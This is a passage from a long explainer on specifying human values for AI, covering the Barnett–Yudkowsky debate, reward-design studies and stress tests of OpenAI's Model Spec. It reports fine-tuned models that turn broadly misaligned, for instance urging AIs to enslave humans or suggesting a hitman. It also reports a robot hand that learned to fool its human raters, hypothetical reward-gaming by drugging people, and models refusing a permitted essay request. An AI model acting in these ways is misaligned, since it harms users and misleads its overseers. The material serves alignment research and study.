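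Their most important criticism is of what they call moral packaging, where whoever writes the scenario has already picked out the facts that matter. By their count, only one of the 69 papers avoided this by giving a model raw information and leaving it to find the morally relevant details. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. A model might judge correctly that consent is invalid if the patient was drunk, and still miss the one line in forty pages of hospital notes that mentions the drinking.

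Snoswell and colleagues would rather test how well a model reasons and how consistent its judgments are. That is a sensible aim for an AI that gives moral advice, but people often fail to meet the same standard. Most people in the experiment by Cushman, Young and Hauser could not adequately justify their verdicts about intended harm. Testing whether a machine can learn values from text also has to start with its verdicts, because a learned specification that gets them wrong is useless however well the model argues.

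### Barnett's argument and the foreword

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that these abilities should have changed some minds. He separated three achievements: an AI might understand human values, in the sense that the information is somewhere inside it; it might give people a usable function that openly rates any outcome they describe; or it might care about human values and act on them. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, and that GPT-4 was no proof of caring. But he claimed that MIRI had said the usable function would be hard to build, and that GPT-4 was already close to one that judged about as well as an average person.

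Barnett had some good evidence about what MIRI used to say. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. He also argued against raising the standard afterwards. The phrase in the 2007 story about the burning building is "all the judgments you would make", which sets a human standard rather than a superhuman one.

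In a May 2024 foreword to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies that he or MIRI ever thought a superintelligence would have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He writes that the story isn't about an AI, and that its point is the algorithmic complexity of those values. That point is part of a larger argument about how much has to get into what a superintelligence *wants*. He had told Barnett in 2023 that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and much harder.

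Barnett replied that a usable function would also make the harder task easier. Developers could connect it to the AI, which would then only need to care about the function's output, and a reference to a function is short. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect an abstract function to anything. Something physical has to carry its output, such as a person pressing a button, and an AI that wants the button pressed might drug the person or build a robot to press it. Barnett was more hopeful about supervision, because judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one and people can use other software to help them check.

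The foreword and Barnett each have a point about the history. The foreword is right about what the 2007 post argues, and GPT-4 did not make the description of human values any shorter. But people naturally read a story about a device that ruins every wish as a warning about specifying what one wants. One reader who reviewed Barnett's post for LessWrong found it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI, and thought the community had changed its mind between 2007 and 2023 about whether anyone could safely extract approximate human values in a convenient form. Barnett admitted a year later that careless wording had made his post easy to misread. His narrower claim still holds, since people can now get a reasonable moral judgment on almost any situation by describing it to a language model.

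Part of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. If it means what people say when asked, a language model can reproduce it fairly well. MIRI's writers often meant what people would want if they had thought and learned much more. No text records that, so a model could only extrapolate it.

A critic in the discussion of Barnett's post compared his solution to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That instruction is also short, and nobody thinks it makes a superintelligence safe. Others replied that a stranger on the telephone lacks context and is far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the AI that decides. This reply addresses speed and context, but it doesn't explain why the AI would follow the model's advice.

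Learning about values is separate from acting on them, and Snoswell and colleagues think that current models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. It is hard to say what would count as a model "really" caring. A more practical question, which Vojta Kovařík raised in a comment on Barnett's post, is whether it cares *robustly*. He thinks current models do care about people's preferences, but that the problem was always to make powerful AIs care robustly. That means having no competing aims, generalising correctly to new situations, and continuing to care when the AI pursues its goals much harder. Researchers can test at least the first two. The wider dispute continued in November 2025, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to a new book by Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

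### Learnable, short and easy to point to

Distinguishing three properties makes the argument easier to follow. A concept is learnable if a machine can apply it correctly after seeing a feasible number of examples. It is short if a small program could produce it from scratch. It is easy to point to if a brief instruction can identify it to a system that has already learned it.

A full description of English grammar is very long, yet the grammar is learnable, and the words "answer in English" are a short way to refer to it. A pseudorandom number generator, by contrast, can be written in a few lines of code, but if it is well designed, nobody can learn to predict its next digit from the earlier ones.

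Algorithmic complexity makes the idea of pointing to values precise. Let *V* be a person's values and *M* everything that a trained model has learned. *K*(*V*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *V*, and *K*(*V* | *M*) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also use *M*. Suppose that *V* takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, to describe. If *M* contains *V* as one of about a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to identify it (2²⁰ ≈ 1 million). *K*(*V*) is still 8,000 bits, so complexity of value still holds, but the part that somebody has to supply is 400 times shorter. Yudkowsky's foreword is about *K*(*V*), while Barnett's argument is about *K*(*V* | *M*).

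Twenty bits are enough to pick out *V* only if developers know where it is in *M*. They usually don't, so they use examples to show which concept they mean. But *M* also contains "what people say is good", "what a rater would approve of" and "what sounds good coming from a chatbot". If these concepts all agree with *V* on every example, even ten thousand examples will not distinguish them from *V*. Training might then select whichever concept is easiest to reach, even if the model has learned *V* well.

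Participants in the debate noticed that complexity matters less here than one might expect. If developers had no influence over an AI's goals, the chance of hitting a 20-bit target by luck would be about one in a million. The chance of hitting an 8,000-bit target would be far lower. Developers wouldn't sensibly rely on luck in either case, so how well they can steer the AI's goals matters most.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

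*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental discovery, first reported in 2025, that bears on how easy good and bad are to point to. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the reply contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

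Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained a model on secure code, or on the same insecure code with requests explaining that it was for, say, a security lesson. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself. Training a model on number sequences full of 666 and 911, which another model had produced when told to be evil, led to similar misalignment.

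The 6,000 examples never mention husbands or dictators, so they can't have taught the model what is bad in those areas. The model must already have had some link between careless code and murderous advice, which people would describe by saying that both are bad. One explanation is that the model contains a compact representation of good and bad, and that fine-tuning on one kind of bad behavior shifted the model toward bad behavior in general.

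*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues, who found patterns of internal activity in language models that predicted emergent misalignment. They called these patterns "misaligned persona" features, and changing them changed the models' behaviour.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the internal directions that produce misaligned answers exist in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical replies twice, once after an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that the speaker was careful. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two readings and kept the four main directions of difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. The directions for different subject areas overlapped by 0.51 on a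 scale from 0 to 1, whereas random ones would overlap by less than 0.001. When Nadaf blocked the shared directions during harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to the model without fine-tuning it made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is the best evidence for a compact handle, but it comes from a single model of moderate size. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so Nadaf may have prevented the learning altogether rather than just keeping the habit from spreading. The contrast was also between a reckless speaker and a careful one, which is only a small part of the difference between bad and good.

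An attempt to repair a misaligned model suggests that good behavior has several parts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave 40.7% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning also lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding back a direction for honesty, taken from the model before the fine-tuning, raised that score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another. Since the old direction still worked, the model had apparently kept its representation of honesty while behaving less honestly. But misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, so more than half of them remained even though the model scored higher on honesty than it had before the fine-tuning.

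In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against a single handle. They trained models on four kinds of harmful data and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. The closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal activity, the more evil the answer tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, with the same content, made the trained models much less misaligned. When they simply told a model to be evil, distance had no consistent link to how evil its answers were.

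They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in one of the models. The directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had caused misalignment through the same internal mechanism, removing either direction should have reduced the misaligned answers.

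Corrective training leads to a similar conclusion. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that researchers trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added an instruction that resembled the original coding data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned.

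The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in GPT-4o but in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Those models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem. Betley and colleagues had doubted this would work, based on one smaller model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models' internal activity drifted back and forth during training, whether they were becoming more or less aligned, and suggests that surface properties of the data cause some of the effect. If the link between kinds of badness is clearest in the largest models, models may acquire it as they learn more about people, but two models are too few to show this.

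Even a perfect handle of this kind would not settle much about how to specify human values. A model that praises Nazis and recommends hitmen has moved towards a crude, easily recognised stereotype of evil. Specifying worthwhile happiness would require a handle for much finer distinctions, such as how much a pleasant illusion is worth, and none of these experiments tested for one. A handle for evil also does not automatically specify what is good, since a machine can avoid everything villainous and still produce a future that nobody would want.

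### How exact does a copy have to be?

A learned copy of human values will contain errors, which could be disastrous if Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile. Each of his examples removes one whole value, such as boredom or contact with reality. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reports the AI researcher Katja Grace's objection that these are quite specific ways of differing slightly from human values. A model trained on millions of descriptions of good lives is unlikely to leave out the fact that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy them. It is more likely to make many small errors, and Yudkowsky's examples don't show that those would be disastrous.

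Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has found. A slightly wrong measure of value may track true value well among ordinary options. But a powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of options, where the measure can stop tracking true value, and the option with the highest score may then be no better than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why this happens.

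When a search covers many options, rare but large errors in a learned copy of human values can matter more than small, common ones. Suppose that the copy's scores correlate with true value at 0.9, and that both follow bell curves. The best of a million options will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and the option that the copy ranks highest will be about 4.4 above, only a tenth less. Now suppose that the copy also gives an enormous, undeserved score to one option in 100,000. A set of a thousand options has about a 1% chance of including such an option. A set of a million will include about ten, and the copy will almost certainly rank one of them highest, though its true value could be anything. A test on a few hundred ordinary cases would probably not reveal the flaw.

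Whether value is fragile in this sense therefore depends on the copy's rare, large errors, and we can learn little about those from its average accuracy. Neural networks do make such errors. Researchers have changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with great confidence. Grace's argument is a good objection to the idea that every small error is ruinous, but it is less reassuring when a machine searches hard for the highest score.

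Carlsmith himself doubts the argument because it would prove too much. It sets no threshold below which a difference in values is harmless, so it should apply between people too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of one perfect experience, or with life in a perfect simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal future would be almost worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure would each think the other's ideal future wasted the universe. Pushed far enough, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after reading a book that changes them a little.

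Defenders can reply that people would agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Defenders can also accept the conclusion and say that no single person should have unlimited power over the future either. That seems right, and it changes the question from how exact the values are to how much power anyone gets. Yudkowsky argues that errors in values are more worrying than errors in beliefs, because an agent with a false belief makes wrong predictions and can learn from them, but nothing in the world corrects an agent whose goals are slightly off.

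Yudkowsky doesn't demand that the first powerful AIs have an exact copy of human values. In a passage Barnett quotes, he says that alignment is hard even if the aim is only "please don't disassemble literally everyone". In the discussion of Barnett's post, he wrote that developers should aim an AI at concepts such as having a low impact on the world, rather than at a model's picture of human moral talk. He thought these concepts were missing from the training text because people don't have those values. A commenter replied that people write about them all the time. If the commenter is right, a language model may be able to identify caution as readily as goodness, and errors in a machine's copy of human values would matter much less if the machine were cautious.

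## What happens when experts write objectives and principles

Several AI researchers have proposed very short goals for an AI, though they might be expected to know better than most people how hard it is to specify a goal. At a conference in 2009, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that the best goal would be to keep getting better at compressing the data from its senses. Newton's law of gravitation compresses data by letting an astronomer replace a long table of planetary positions with a formula and a few numbers. An AI with this goal would therefore do science, and Schmidhuber thought it would make art too.

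By his own account, Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would do something else, such as building a device that encrypts a million ones with a secret key and then reveals the key. Before the key appears, the digits look random and take about a million bits to store. Afterwards, the key and the instruction "a million ones" are enough to reproduce them. The AI would gain almost a million bits without any science or art, and could immediately do it again. Yudkowsky has since listed Schmidhuber's proposal as a warning to people who want to reduce all human value to one principle. Schmidhuber had checked that the things he valued would score well under his rule, but he apparently hadn't checked whether something else would score higher.

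In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine could easily tell such a picture from a human being. He was right, and today's image models could do the same, but Yudkowsky was worried about the machine's goal, as in his later dispute with Barnett, and not its ability to recognise people. Better recognition also wouldn't stop the machine from drugging real people to keep them smiling.

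AI researchers may have a special reason to expect a short answer. Yudkowsky argues that reasoning about facts has a simple core, roughly to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as finding fruit, and people later used the same brains to discover general relativity. He thinks ethics has no such core, so a machine that behaves well on several kinds of problem may still fail on the next. Someone who has watched one learning method succeed at many tasks could easily expect ethics to work the same way, though this is a guess about researchers' psychology. Yudkowsky has written that in the 1990s he himself expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was right and do it.

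These stories show that experts can make the mistake, but not how often they do. Critics retell them because the proposals fail so clearly, and nobody has counted the researchers who never made such a proposal.

### Four numbers for a hungry agent

Studies have measured how often people make mistakes when they write objectives. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. A designer writes the reward function, which determines how many points each situation earns. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning one hour to train a program in a small simulated world. Seventeen were PhD students, and only one was a postdoctoral researcher.

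The world was a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it could not eat while thirsty. Its task was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. Participants chose how many points the agent received in each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

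Participants could easily have written a correct answer by copying the task, giving one point for every step when the agent is not hungry and nothing otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could have learned from this. Yet 97% of participants added hints, such as points for not being thirsty, and 53% submitted point values that rewarded the wrong behaviour in at least one layout. 83% of the reward functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

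One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. This ranking of individual moments looks reasonable, but the agent adds up its points over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns after ten steps. The agent earns 2.7 points on the way to the food and 1 for a single meal, then loses about 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The trip totals about −5 points, whereas staying at the water and drinking for the same 19 steps earns 5.7, so the agent scores highest by drinking forever and never eating.

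Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that points accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the errors. This misunderstanding of the machine has little to do with values, since everybody knew what the agent should do and the instructions stated it in one sentence. The study therefore can't show that experts underestimate how complex their values are, but it does show that they can know exactly what they want, have a short and correct specification in front of them, and still write a different one.

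Testing the agent did not reliably correct the mistakes. Participants tried about four reward functions each. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. This is a strict standard, because participants were choosing numbers for a particular algorithm. But Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions in simulations and found that changing how much weight the agent gave to future points changed their ranking almost completely. A designer who sees an agent do well learns how well one reward function works with one algorithm, but may still know little about the reward function itself.

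*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) comes closer to testing the underestimation claim, because it also asked participants which kind of specification felt easier. Fifteen people, most without any training in AI, watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They specified each behaviour once as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a table of points. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier, but only 8 of the group's 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of its 45 tables.

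The most common mistake was to include something that was true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when it had put the suitcase down by the end. When Rani and colleagues made the videos show which facts became false, five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 tables right, so much of the original failure came from misunderstanding what a goal was supposed to list. Participants found goals easier than tables, though not necessarily easy, but how easy the task felt was still a poor guide to how well they did it.

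Another 15 people saw correct specifications and picked which of three videos each would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for tables. Choosing among three videos is much easier than writing a specification, but the result suggests that people can often tell what a specification would produce even if they could not have written it.

### Published rewards that favour a crash

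In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the points given to a car that stays parked with those given to a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions gave more points for the crash.

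This can happen when a car earns points for progress and the penalty for a crash is too small to cancel them. Even a penalty that looks severe may be far too small. Suppose that staying parked is worth 0 points, a completed trip 100, and a trip that ends in a crash −900. If *p* is the share of trips that succeed, driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked when

100*p* − 900(1 − *p*) = 0,

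which gives *p* = 0.9. A car that crashed on every tenth trip would score as well as one that never moved. If trips were ten kilometres long and crashes happened halfway, it would crash every 95 kilometres. To make driving worthwhile only for cars that crash less than once in a million kilometres, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 10 million points.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for all nine reward functions. None required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such drivers. (One of the nine was for a racing game, to which real safety standards don't apply.)

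Designers can defend a small crash penalty on the grounds that a large one at the start of training may teach the car never to move, and that crashes in a simulator hurt nobody. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves, while keeping a separate statement of the real goal. Of the 19 papers they studied closely, 13 clearly added hints to the reward, such as points for staying in the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. None that used hints described such a separation. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

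These designers surely knew that a crash is worse than staying parked, but they had not checked whether their reward values ranked the two outcomes that way. The eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had all adjusted the rewards until the car drove acceptably, so they did not yet need to ask what the numbers meant.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

In a 2012 study by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, even though moral philosophers spend years thinking about hard cases. They gave several hundred philosophers and two comparison groups dilemmas, including trolley cases, in different orders. Someone who has just judged the case of pushing a man off a footbridge, for example, tends to judge diverting a trolley more harshly. The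 order also affected whether philosophers afterwards endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect.

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that the order of the cases affected philosophers no less when they said they were experts on the issues or already had a stable opinion. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effect either. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases, and found that the ethicists were slightly less biased on some of them. Expertise may therefore help a little, but far less than one would hope.

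If a philosopher would endorse a principle after seeing the cases in one order and reject it after seeing them in another, the principle is a poor candidate for a machine's permanent instructions. Order effects are not always mistakes, since the first case may reveal something relevant about the second. Reaching an unstable verdict is also different from underestimating complexity.

In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must contain regular patterns that predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse may meet both conditions, but someone who predicts politics many years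 ahead does not. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is correct.

Alignment researchers meet these conditions only for some questions. Someone who trains small agents can see within minutes that a reward function has failed, and after a few hundred failures may have a good sense of what to avoid. People who work with chatbots every day also get plenty of feedback, although developers keep replacing the models. But nobody has ever given a goal to a machine far more capable than any person, so intuitions that the goal would be safe or disastrous have had no feedback. Moral verdicts are even harder to check, because no later event proves them wrong the way a building's collapse proves its design wrong. Specialists can also share a mistake, as the decision scientists did when they underestimated how well people can report their own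 attribute weights.

Yudkowsky's reply to Schmidhuber was persuasive because anyone can calculate how many bits the encryption device would save, without relying on anybody's trained intuition.

### Principles in ordinary language

Chatbot developers also write their objectives as principles in ordinary language. The best known example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, said that one section was "intended to be comprehensive, fully covering all the reasons" for a model to refuse a request.

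Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts and gaps in such documents. They began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests that set two of these values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%. After removing near-duplicates, the team gave more than 300,000 requests to twelve leading models. The models' answers diverged widely on more than 70,000.

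Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed public document of its kind at the time. Three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether each answer complied, and the majority decided. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Requests | All five models complied | At least one did not | None complied |
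|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| With wide disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| With wide disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most revealing. If five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that keeps the rules. In one such case, the request could have helped with legitimate research but also carried a risk that the section on refusals did not list. A model that answered would ignore the possible harm, and a model that refused would violate the instruction to assume that users mean well. OpenAI had intended the section to be comprehensive, and it still had a gap. (An intention to be comprehensive is not proof that OpenAI believed it had succeeded.)

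Some problems did not appear as violations. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and others offered no alternative. The judges counted every answer as compliant, although the answers with suggestions were clearly more useful.

The judges also interpreted the document differently. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time. Given how often each objected to an answer, they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance, so their agreement was 42% of the way from chance to perfect. One disagreement was about a parent who wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, but Anthropic's judge counted leaving out two well-established theories as an inaccuracy.

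The Model Spec did not cause every failure. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec requires them to present any point of view. Zhang and colleagues consider this a conflict between principles, but the models may have failed to follow an instruction. The requests were also deliberately difficult, and most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so they were testing a competitor's document. Even so, all five models complied with about three-quarters of the requests chosen at random. The Model Spec gave useful guidance in most of these cases but was incomplete. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a living document that changes as OpenAI finds "new cases that require specification".

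The Decoder describes Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude as basically a list of individual principles. The January 2026 version mostly explains reasons. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to understand its situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself" and could also find the best action in situations the rules fail to anticipate. The document applies to Anthropic's general-access models. It is 84 pages long and its main intended reader is Claude, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

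Anthropic kept a few hard constraints, things Claude should never do. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) gives the example of helping with biological weapons. A firm rule will sometimes give the wrong answer in a strange case, but people can easily check whether a model has followed it, and a clever user has less to argue with. Firm rules therefore make much more sense where one mistake could kill many people and exceptions are very rare than for questions such as how bluntly to criticise someone's novel.

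OpenAI made a similar change on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules and added guidance on how a model should use context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what somebody wants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that OpenAI kept firm safety boundaries. OpenAI also admits that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

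Unlike the earlier short proposals, OpenAI's five values rely on what its models have already learned about words such as "care" and "harm". But such words leave a lot open. The judges in the stress test could not agree on what a much more detailed text required, and a model has even more room for interpretation when it has a value and no rule. Examples can narrow the choice, but only if they are hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning several considerations favour the same answer. If honesty and kindness both recommend the same reply, the example doesn't show which matters more when they conflict. He also thinks the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so the change may be smaller than the new structure suggests.

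### Why the specifications failed

If these failures came from a false sense of simplicity, they would support Yudkowsky's explanation. But there are other possible causes.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) attributes flawed reward functions to a lack of foresight. Designers write a reward that works in the situations they thought of, and then the machine meets one they hadn't. The paper therefore proposes that a machine should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and be cautious in unfamiliar situations. The hungry agent fits this account fairly well, since many reward functions worked only when food and water were close together. The driving papers do not fit it, because anyone who designs a self-driving car can foresee a crash.

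Time pressure could explain some of the mistakes people made in an hour, but not those in published papers or in a document that OpenAI had revised several times. More time might not have helped with the hungry agent, because participants who found a correct reward function usually kept editing it.

Some of the conflicts in the Model Spec come from real disagreement about what a model should do. One user wanted to turn a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into slang and emojis for social media. Google's judge approved of the model's refusal, and Anthropic's judged that the user was entitled to the rewrite. People would disagree about this too, and describing any one person's values more accurately would not settle it. OpenAI solves part of the problem by specifying whose instructions take priority when the company, a developer and a user want different things. Self-driving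 cars raise the same problem because passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators want different things from them. But none of these groups wants a car to crash when it could have stayed parked, so disagreement cannot explain the worst of the published rewards.

False simplicity fits the proposals of Schmidhuber and Hibbard best, because each proposed basing a machine's motivation on one idea. Even there, it is hard to distinguish from a lack of foresight, since both lead to a rule that fails in cases the author had not considered. An author who thinks goodness is simple will expect few exceptions or none, while one who merely can't think of the exceptions may still be sure they exist and will leave room for them. The studies of reward design did not record what the designers expected, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

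Anthropic and OpenAI have both written that they expect models to meet situations that no rule covers. This is evidence that the people who write principles for leading models don't think the job is easy. It is weaker evidence about their intuitions, because they may have learned to expect gaps from years of finding them in earlier versions.

### Checking an intuition

A researcher who feels sure that a goal would be good enough can start by explaining step by step how a machine would pursue it, including what the machine would measure, the easiest way to raise that measure, and what the world would look like afterwards. The experiments on political policies suggest that listing reasons in the goal's favour is not enough. Schmidhuber gave good reasons for his proposal, but one notices the encryption device only by asking what the easiest way to score would be.

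The researcher can then compare the rule with verdicts that nobody disputes. Knox and colleagues recommend taking two outcomes, one obviously better than the other, and calculating which gets more points. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed flaws in seven of the nine driving rewards. Their break-even calculation can reveal a problem even when the reward function ranks the outcomes correctly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a more general measure of how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's, but warns that the measure may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't match what they believe. Given how much the order of cases affects even philosophers' verdicts, it would be wise to collect verdicts in different orders and on different days.

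New cases are a harder test of a rule than familiar ones. Before a colleague tries the rule on new cases, the researcher should predict how often it will fail. Even if the rule passes 50 randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 6%. A machine that searches for the highest score may also seek out the cases in which the rule fails.

A flaw in an objective may show up in cases that don't look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that picks driving situations to help a designer find mistakes in a reward function. In tests with simulated designers, the situations it picked were more useful than random ones or those that looked hardest. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward function led the self-driving car to crash. Similarly, a researcher who tests a moral rule only on trolley problems could miss its failures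 in ordinary situations.

Other people are often better at finding counterexamples to a proposal than the person who wrote it, who has usually focused on the cases that inspired it. Klein recommends a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. This makes it easier to voice doubts, since everybody has to give a reason for the failure. Zhang and colleagues showed that language models can add far more cases than a team could. However, these models may miss the same things as the model under test.

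Failing to find a counterexample to a rule is weak evidence that the rule is complete unless somebody has searched hard, so it helps to record when each counterexample is found. If people find as many new kinds of failure in the tenth hour of searching as in the first, the rule is still far from complete, however obvious it feels.

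## What human feedback captures and loses

Developers who cannot write down what makes an answer good can ask people to recognise it instead. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. It is hard to define a backflip by joint angles and forces, but people can see which of two short video clips looks more like one. The robot learned from about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

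Values also look well suited to learning from human feedback. Most people can tell which of two replies is more condescending, even though few could define condescension. If goodness seems simple only because people can't see the work their brains do to judge it, they can still give feedback by reporting the result.

However, people can judge only what they see. In another early experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The people giving feedback knew what grasping is, but they couldn't judge depth from a flat image.

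### From choices to a single score

A reward model learns to predict people's choices, which are often forced, by giving each answer a score *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the scores into a prediction:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

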